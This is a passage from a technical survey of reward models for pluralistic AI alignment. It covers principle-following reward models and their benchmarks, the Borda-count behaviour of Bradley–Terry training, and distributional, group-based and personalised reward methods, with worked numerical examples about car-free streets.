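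Judges agree less when they have to rate how strongly a text expresses a value, and a reward needs that kind of rating. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value on a scale from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). Ratings of the same text changed sign between models 48% of the time. Rewording the instructions changed a rating by 3.6 points on average.

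Comparisons were more stable. Kim and colleagues had the models rank texts, mostly two at a time, and fitted scores to the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which is identical to the Bradley–Terry model for pairs. Sign changes fell to 29%, and agreement with human-labelled rankings rose from 77.4% to 84.2%. A judge can score a new response by ranking it against texts whose scores are known. However, every value needs its own set of reference texts, which makes the method less general.

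### Training on written principles

Principle-following reward models take a value statement, or any other criterion, as an instruction. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. A typical principle is to prefer clear, concise language without jargon. The team used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for RABench, a benchmark they built alongside the model.

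For each principle and prompt, several language models wrote responses. Four leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored and ranked the responses by how well they followed the principle, and an algorithm extracted an ordering that most of the four supported. This produced about 4,000 training examples. For RABench, two people also checked every ordering, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 1,002 that both accepted. The checkers agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57.

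RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. It receives a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, and it writes out its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it with the reinforcement learning method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several evaluations of the same list, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. Most of an evaluation's reward depends on how well it matches the consensus ordering, with larger penalties for reversing two responses of very different quality.

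On RABench, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, but it had some advantage because it had helped to produce the labels. Qwen3-8B reached 71.3% without further training, and three conventional reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the correct evaluations, without the reinforcement learning used for RewardAnything, its score fell to 62.3%. They attribute the drop to memorisation.

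RABench tests unseen principles, but only from familiar categories. For a model trained on dozens of principles about style, another one is something between a new wording and a new value. Yu and colleagues also tried one principle from outside the 200, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. They trained an assistant using RewardAnything with this principle as the only reward. The assistant then refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals to unsafe ones. This is the closest the study comes to testing a moral value, but it is a single case, and many developers already train assistants to behave this way.

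### Extracting principles from human feedback

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from a public dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators explained in a few sentences what was good or bad about a real response. A language model turned each explanation into principles with yes-or-no verdicts, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one.

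Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA then dropped verdicts of "partially" and kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles survived. After merging those that different annotators had applied to the same response, the researchers had 33,000 training examples with 1,414 distinct principles. More than half of these principles are single words, such as "clarity".

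They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response satisfies a principle. The reward is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the reward is 0. This method is close to the value evaluator Yi and colleagues described in 2023, but it converts the probability to log-odds.

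PrincipleBench, the accompanying benchmark, has 487 pairs of responses. In each pair, three human annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other did not. The seven principles include clarity, accuracy, relevance and completeness. The model chose correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 73.5% for RewardAnything. RewardAnything scored lower partly because generative models that compare two responses had to choose correctly in both orders of presentation. On another benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

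PrincipleBench doesn't hold out any principles from training. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common words in the training principles, so the benchmark tests whether a model can apply familiar criteria to new responses. The consensus filter also removes much of what a pluralistic reward model would need. If one annotator praises an answer for respecting tradition and the other two don't mention it, the filter discards that principle. Wang and colleagues wanted to exclude subjective judgements, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure clarity.

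### When the model writes its own principles

A reward model could also choose its own criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a study from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether this helps. They compared the model's verdicts when it used no principles, principles it generated for each question, and only those generated principles that had led to a verdict matching the known correct answer. They measured the percentage of correct verdicts on two existing benchmarks, one of difficult chat questions and one of precise instructions.

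| Model and benchmark | No principles | Self-generated | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, precise instructions | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, precise instructions | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Self-generated principles made almost no difference in three of the four cases, though they raised Gemma's score on difficult chat by nearly five points. Filtered principles helped in all four. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better principles. They first fine-tuned it on its own successful evaluations, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 when it picked the best response and −1 otherwise. The trained model can write several sets of principles for one question and add up the resulting scores.

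This approach assumes that every question has a known best response. On the question about car-free streets, a filter could keep principles that favour clean air or principles that favour access, depending on whose choice counts as correct. Adding up the scores then combines the model's own criteria into a single judgement. DeepSeek-GRM adapts its criteria to the question, but a user who wants a particular value applied cannot influence them.

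The experiments show that the choice and phrasing of a principle affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues found the same with RewardAnything, which performed better when a principle set clear priorities and structured rules. Residents' statements are unlikely to be as clear or structured. Some newer systems rewrite the criteria they receive. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward model for data science agents that judges long sequences of actions by a list of criteria and can revise the list. Such a revision may correct an oversight in data science, but with value statements it could replace what a resident meant with something easier to judge.

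### How much of a score depends on the principle

A reward model may score well on a principle-following test while making little use of the principle. Clear, accurate responses tend to be better in most respects, so a model that ignores the principle and picks the generally better response will often be right.

The benchmark in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each task also has four versions of the prompt, each describing a situation in which a different response is best. For example, one version might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation that suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Every pair of responses therefore appears under two prompts that reverse the correct order, so a model that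 ranks the responses the same way under every prompt gets exactly half of the comparisons right.

The other two benchmarks have comparable baselines. Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of their model without principles, and Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on similar preference data.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the principle or preference | Accuracy with it | Gain in points |
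|---|---|---|---|
| RABench | 67.4% | 81.9% | 14.5 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | 2.1 |
| RMGAP | 50% | 70.0% (best model) | 20.0 |

The 91.6% on PrincipleBench is the highest of the three scores but the weakest evidence of principle-following. On accuracy and completeness, the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better than the model that received the principle. The 70.0% on RMGAP is stronger evidence, because a model can score above 50% only by responding to the stated preference, but it is still modest. The best of the 24 models Zhou and Li tested picked the right response out of four only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

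RMGAP also tests the effect of new wording alone. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and a model counts as consistent if it ranks the four responses identically under all three versions. Skywork-Reward-V2, the conventional reward model with the best pairwise accuracy, was consistent in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four responses at once, was nearly as accurate but consistent in only 16%. Some of this inconsistency may be harmless, since even swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a failure. But rephrasing a request without changing its meaning could still noticeably change the ranking.

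### From clarity to contested values

None of these benchmarks tests values that people seriously dispute. RABench and PrincipleBench cover text quality, and RMGAP covers style, in English only. Zhou and Li list cultural context among the factors they leave out.

There is some reason to expect that a reward model trained to apply some value statements can also apply new ones. Both "be concise" and "respect tradition" require the model to interpret the statement, find the relevant parts of a response and adjust its ranking. Training on many principles also seems to help a model apply individual ones. When Wang and colleagues restricted their model to the principle of accuracy, it scored 81.9% on a general benchmark, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on a single fixed principle, but the two were about equal on a second benchmark.

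People agree that clarity is good, and they can usually settle whether an explanation is clear by looking at the text. Moral values such as tradition are harder because people may disagree both about whether they are good and about what they require. One resident might defend the weekly market as a tradition that needs car access, while another regards car-free streets as the older tradition. The benchmarks keep only cases where annotators or judging models agree, so they don't measure how a reward model handles such disputes.

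The other difficulty is that a contested value may require the model to rank responses against its own tendencies. Most people want clear answers, so principles of clarity and completeness mostly reinforce what reward models already favour, but a statement that puts obedience to elders above personal choice may not. Developers could test this by adapting RMGAP's design. The model would judge the same two responses about the car-free streets twice, once by "put clean air first" and once by "put access for residents first". A model that followed only its own preference would pick the same response both times and score 50%, however well it wrote about either value.

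### Values a model already knows

Values such as "justice" and "tradition" may be absent from the fine-tuning data, but a model trained on a large part of the written record has already encountered them. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye et al., 2024) collected 453 values from 44 psychological questionnaires and tested whether six language models understood them. The tasks included identifying related values and naming the value behind a statement. With enough context and a well-designed prompt, the models agreed with the established conclusions of value theories more than 80% of the time. The questionnaires are published, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

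Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% on RABench. Fine-tuning on 150 principles added about ten points, which also suggests that the model largely had this ability already.

Knowing where a reward model's ability to generalise to unseen value statements comes from helps predict where it will fail, because pretraining covers some values much better than others and supplies their usual meanings. Suppose a community's charter defines respect for elders as letting them make the final decision. A model could have learned a great deal about respect for elders in pretraining and still reward responses that are merely polite to them.

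Language models can confuse even well-known values when their meanings are similar. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 short Russian texts to 21 language models and asked which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed. The models received only the names of the values, without definitions, so they had to rely on what they had already learned. Across the 20 models that produced usable output, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, with the best model reaching 85.9%. The correct value was among the top three choices 89.2% of the time. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers chose texts on which two other AI systems had agreed. The task was also difficult for people, as two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

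Universalism concerns the welfare of everyone, and benevolence the welfare of people close to oneself. The models misclassified universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9%. They also misclassified tradition as conformity far more often than the reverse. A reward model with these errors could treat a demand for equal access as a wish for charity, or attachment to an inherited custom as obedience.

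### Testing the step from fairness to justice

Yi and colleagues illustrate timeliness with the example of an evaluator trained on fairness that can judge justice without any new data. Because fairness and justice are similar, this ability needs a carefully designed test. Developers would first remove from the fine-tuning data every example labelled for justice or a synonym such as "give people their due".

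The test texts then need to distinguish between the two values, for example fairness, stated as "treat people alike", and justice, stated as "give people what they are owed".

| Text | Fairness | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| The city gives every household the same exemption and keeps its earlier promises. | Supports | Supports |
| The city withdraws ten parking permits by lottery, including one it had sold for life. | Supports | Opposes |
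| The city compensates a shopkeeper whose access it blocked unlawfully, but not neighbours who lost as much trade to lawful roadworks. | Opposes | Supports |
| A recipe for soup. | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The evaluator would get texts like the first and last right by applying fairness, so they cannot show that it has understood justice. If 160 of 200 texts were of this kind, an evaluator that treated the two words as synonyms would score 80% overall but zero on the other 40. Developers should therefore report the results for those 40 separately. An evaluator that guessed between "supports" and "opposes" would get 20 of them right on average, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time.

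Three comparisons would help explain a good result. Developers could give the evaluator the same texts with the fairness statement to confirm that its verdicts change when they should. They could reword the justice statement without changing its meaning to check that the verdicts stay the same. They could also test the original language model without fine-tuning. If it does equally well, the ability came from pretraining and the fairness data contributed nothing.

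Developers could test whether the evaluator follows the value statement or the usual meaning of the word by defining justice in an unfamiliar way, for example "in this charter, justice means that the longest-standing resident's claim comes first". The correct verdicts then depend on that definition, and relying on what it learned about justice from other texts would mislead the evaluator.

Some texts have no single correct label. For example, whether justice requires charging richer residents more for parking depends on what one thinks people are owed. Such texts need a separate label for each stated conception of justice, and an evaluator passes if it gives the right verdict under each one. Averaging the annotators' answers would replace their disagreement with a weak "supports" or "opposes" that nobody holds.

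Passing all of these tests would show only that an evaluator can generalise between closely related value statements. Developers could use Schwartz's circle to test generalisation to less closely related values. They could train a classifier like FULCRA's on nine of the ten values and test it on the tenth, then repeat the test with the tenth value's neighbours also removed from the training data. If the classifier stayed accurate on tradition when only tradition was removed, but its accuracy fell sharply when conformity and security were removed too, it had been relying on those neighbouring values to judge tradition.

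## Averaging: what a single score does to disagreement

A reward model could correctly encode the meaning of every value statement and still misrepresent the people who hold those values. When training fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, the resulting ranking can even differ from that of a majority vote.

### Divided or unsure

As the earlier example of a 73% preference showed, the same scores can fit a divided population and an unsure one. Suppose that in one city 60 of 100 residents always prefer response A and 40 always prefer response B, while in another all 100 are unsure and each chooses A 60% of the time. Both cities get the same difference in score:

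r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Neither collecting choices from more people nor measuring how often residents agree can tell the two cities apart. In both cities, two residents picked at random make the same choice about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The difference appears only when the same person answers twice. Residents of the divided city always repeat their choice, while those of the unsure city do so 52% of the time.

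*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats training from feedback as a form of voting. They report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

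An assistant that always gave answer A would suit the unsure city fairly well, but in the divided city it would give 40 people the answer they consistently like less.

### Training as a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

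Training raises a response's score if the response wins more often than the formula predicts and lowers it if the response wins less often, so training stops when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted average, this proves that the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual averages.

The result applies to a fixed set of responses, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. The reward model must also be able to give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

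For example, let the three positions on car-free streets be A (broad expansion), B (expansion with exemptions), and C (current car access). Suppose 55% of residents rank them A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the fitted scores, with A's set to 0.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
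| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B. The formula predicts from these scores that 63% of residents prefer B to A, but only 45% do. More data would not correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. Removing C puts A first with a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

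With rankings of this form, B stays ahead until more than two-thirds of the population supports A, so the effect is not limited to narrow majorities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example where five people choose a colour and red wins, although three of them prefer blue to every other colour.

C could be just a slightly clumsier rewording of B. Residents might well give the same rankings, and B would then win because the list contained it twice. Language models often produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

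Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win.

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to one that counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first, and a routine step in preparing the data changes which policy the assistant will favour. However, the data no longer distinguish A's 55% victory over B from B's unanimous victory over C.

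Real reward models don't meet the conditions of the Borda result, because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model with shared parameters can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that learned rewards can contradict majority preferences even when annotators compare every pair equally often. Reweighting the training data may help, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a version of the Bradley–Terry method that respects both unanimous and majority preferences.

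### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

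Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% each gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit. They do not conclude that training should always follow the strongest preferences, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

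They also found that averaging works when people's judgements differ from the average only through random error, and the error follows the same pattern for every response. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The harm from averaging therefore depends partly on why annotators disagree.

### Error or real difference

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement rates of 63–73% on three early datasets: Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and the InstructGPT data. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Experts do not necessarily agree more often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average.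 Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

As the example of the two cities shows, these figures cannot separate error from real difference. Asking the same person the same question twice can help separate them, but few datasets include repeated questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. People in this small test were about as consistent with themselves as annotators in other studies were with each other, which suggests that uncertainty causes a good deal of disagreement. But the comparisons concerned how an assistant uses what it remembers about a user, and people may have firmer views on moral questions.

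Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and in 20% of these the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a variation that can hardly reflect a value.

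Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careless ratings may have distorted the original verdicts, but the filter may also have removed people with sincerely permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

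Other evidence points to real differences, though they concern taste more than morality. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious, played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

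The free-text answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed contain disagreements that come closer to being about values. Among people who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Among those who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, some because they saw them as censorship. These people raised the subject themselves and often gave reasons, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

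Developers need different remedies for the two causes of disagreement. Clearer instructions and more labels can reduce error, but where people really are divided, more labels only give a more precise measure of the division. Developers could estimate how much disagreement comes from each cause by repeating a small share of the questions.

### Estimating a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats the score as normally distributed. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

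P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training finds the means and deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. A second version, called categorical, divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts the probability of each step.

In the streets example, only 55% of residents prefer A to B, and the same share prefer A to C, although everyone prefers B to C. DPL can account for this by giving A's score a wide spread. One fit gives A a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 0 and −0.3 and standard deviations of 0.1. It predicts 55% for A over B, 56% for A over C and 98% for B over C, which is much closer to the residents' choices than the single scores were.

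The model still has to rank the responses. Ranking by mean puts A first. A cautious rule that compares the low end of each distribution puts B first, because A's low end is far worse. DPL makes the choice between these rules visible but does not determine which one to use.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's data. In half of the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one, but the reward model did not receive the criterion used. The researchers counted how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions of DPL ranked each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

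| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

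DPL detected the hidden difference. In the version with a mean and deviation, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone, 77% when it trained on harmlessness alone, and only 53% when it trained on both. But the improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious rule. Without it, both versions of DPL favoured the harmful response more often than the single score did.

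A cautious rule suits this test because a helpful but dangerous response should lose. Among people with different values, the same rule would let strong objections from a few outweigh the support of many. The test also involved two sets of instructions, a simpler division than the one between such people.

Zhang and colleagues tested DPL's training method on real disagreement. They measured how well a model could tell pairs that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conventional reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 because they often favoured one response just as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. DPL scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, but it predicted preferences less accurately than a conventional model, by about 11 to 13 points. A modified method, which also learned from ties and from the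 strength of each preference, avoided this loss and scored 0.62 and 0.58. A model with these scores would still misjudge many divided pairs.

A wide distribution may reflect people's uncertainty as well as disagreement between them, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as hidden context. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent separate clusters of ratings. Wang, He and colleagues found such clusters in 28% of cases when people rated the helpfulness of the same response. Researchers have tried to represent these groups directly with mixtures and calibrated sets of reward functions.

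### When a compromise is the right answer

A defender of averaging could reply that B deserves to win because nobody ranks expansion with exemptions last, while 45% of residents rank broad expansion last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. Halpern and colleagues add the classic criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. Blandness may be an acceptable drawback in a public notice about street closures.

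This defence is most convincing when one answer, such as a public notice, has to serve everyone. An assistant that answers each resident separately could give different answers, but a single score would push it towards the same compromise for all. Later training can also magnify one answer's small lead in score.

The compromise must also be acceptable to the people who have to live with it. Rankings do not show whether it is, because a second choice may be nearly as good as the first or barely tolerable. Developers could ask people directly whether a response is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. For example, people may date Malaysia's independence to 1957,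 when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A reply that explains both dates could be acceptable to both groups.

Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. Two or more responses were acceptable for 79% of prompts, but this is weak evidence that those answers reflect different cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more acceptable responses. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the losing responses on local or cultural grounds.

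Finally, the winner must be a real compromise. If C is only a rewording of B, then B wins because of duplication, not because it reconciles anyone. The Pell Grant example has no compromise option, since a response either mentions the grants or leaves them out. Averaging then selects what the majority prefers, however much the minority needs the information.

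## Representing disagreement: mixtures, personal rewards and distributions

Developers can preserve disagreement by giving each response several scores instead of one. The main designs differ in what they learn, what data they need about people and what they produce for each response.

| Design | What training produces | Data needed about people | Output for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group rewards | A reward model for each group | Several choices per person, linked by an identifier | One score per group |
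| Personal rewards | A shared model and a way to adapt it to each person | Several choices per person, including each new user | One score per person |
| Calibrated sets | A few reward functions with weights | Several people's choices on each pair, without identifiers | One score per function |
| Score distributions | A range of possible scores | Preference pairs or ratings, without identifiers | A distribution, which developers can reduce to one number |

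### Group rewards and the worst-off group

When two groups supply the training data, an ordinary reward model learns a weighted average of their preferences. Suppose 80% of the choices come from a group that prefers response A to response B 90% of the time, and 20% from a group that prefers A only 10% of the time. Then 74% of all choices favour A, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05 points. A model trained on the majority alone would put A ahead by 2.20 points, and one trained on the minority alone would put B ahead by the same amount. The shared model is therefore wrong by 1.15 points for the majority and by 3.24 for the minority.

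Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a more general result. If a group supplies a share η of the data, the parameters of the shared reward model differ from those of a model fitted to that group alone by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

D is an upper limit on the size of the features the model uses to calculate the reward. The group's distinctiveness, ε, is how much farther it is from some reference group than any other group is. For a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference between their probabilities of choosing A, so ε is 0.8 in the example. A policy trained on the shared reward then scores lower, by the group's own standard, than a policy trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

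Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it applies only to groups with a positive ε. If one group wants to expand car-free streets broadly, another wants to keep the present access, and a third is halfway between them, the bound covers the two extremes but not the middle group. The benchmark is also demanding, because no single policy can match a tailor-made one for every group when the groups want different things. A better way of combining rewards can therefore only distribute the shortfall differently.

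MaxMin-RLHF distributes it in favour of the worst-off group. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that gives their choices the highest probability, then retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It needs to know which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about them. The policy is then trained to maximise

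(average reward of the group with the lowest average) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

In practice, each training step finds the group that is currently worst off and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

The researchers first tested the method on film reviews, where an 80% majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy's reviews were both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, unlike broadly expanding access and keeping it as it is.

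In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 71.6% and 42.0%. The clustering algorithm put every simulated annotator in the correct group within four rounds. On 50 test prompts, the MaxMin policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on the ten-to-one data with a single reward beat the starting model 55.1% and 45.1% of the time.

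Finding the worst-off group requires comparing scores across groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could prevent it from ever counting as worst off. Developers must therefore put the groups' scores on a common scale, and their choice of scale helps determine which group the policy serves.

### Personal rewards from a few choices

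Developers can avoid dividing people into groups by training one model that adapts to each person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed a method of this kind, known as VPL. An encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and infers a probability distribution over a vector z, a list of numbers that summarises the person's preferences. The reward model receives z along with the prompt and response, so the same response can score differently for different people. Training maximises

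(average log-probability of the person's choices, given z) − (distance of z's distribution from a standard one)

The second term discourages the encoder from inferring more about a person than their choices support. The model can adapt to a new user from a few comparisons (two to eight in the language experiments) without retraining. VPL can also select the comparisons that should reveal most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of comparisons needed for the same performance.

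Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the rewards varied widely between values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for everyone. They therefore replaced the raw score with the average probability that the person would prefer the response to others in the data. This puts every user's scores on the same scale, from 0 to 1, but does not measure how much each person cares. If one student needs information about Pell Grants and another finds it mildly annoying, the scores don't show that the first student cares more.

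The language experiments used simulated users. In one, part of the task was to distinguish users who chose the more helpful response from users who chose the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which the two types agreed. A reward model with no information about the user can do little better than chance on such data. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, VPL correctly predicted 76.4% of choices, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary reward model. With four types of user and the smaller GPT-2, VPL's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model.

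*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework that places people and responses in the same space. It uses the ideal point model from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The framework learns a small number of shared prototypes and treats each person's ideal point as a weighted average of them.

Suppose the space is a line, with keeping the present access at 0, expansion with exemptions at 0.6 and broad expansion at 1. A resident who gives weights of 0.3 to a prototype at 0 and 0.7 to a prototype at 1 has an ideal point at 0.7. The squared distances to the three responses are 0.49, 0.01 and 0.09, so expansion with exemptions scores best. For a new resident, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. This takes less data than training a separate reward model, but PAL cannot represent a resident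 whose ideal point lies outside the range of the prototypes.

In tests with simulated groups, PAL's accuracy approached 100% when it had enough data and at least as many prototypes as groups. Chen and colleagues also added colour filters to images from a real preference dataset to create two artificial groups with different tastes. PAL reached 95.2% accuracy on this modified dataset, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same preferences.

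### Pairwise calibration

Many datasets record how several people voted on each pair of responses without recording who cast which vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to learn a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response.

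Suppose two-thirds of residents rank the positions on car-free streets A (broad expansion), B (expansion with exemptions), C (current access), and one-third rank them B, C, A. Three reward functions with equal weights can represent them:

| Reward function | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the three functions prefer A to B, two prefer A to C, and all three prefer B to C. These shares match those among the residents exactly, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would give A and B equal scores because their average win rates are both two-thirds. The size of the gaps does not affect calibration, so the second function's larger gap between A and B gives it no extra influence.

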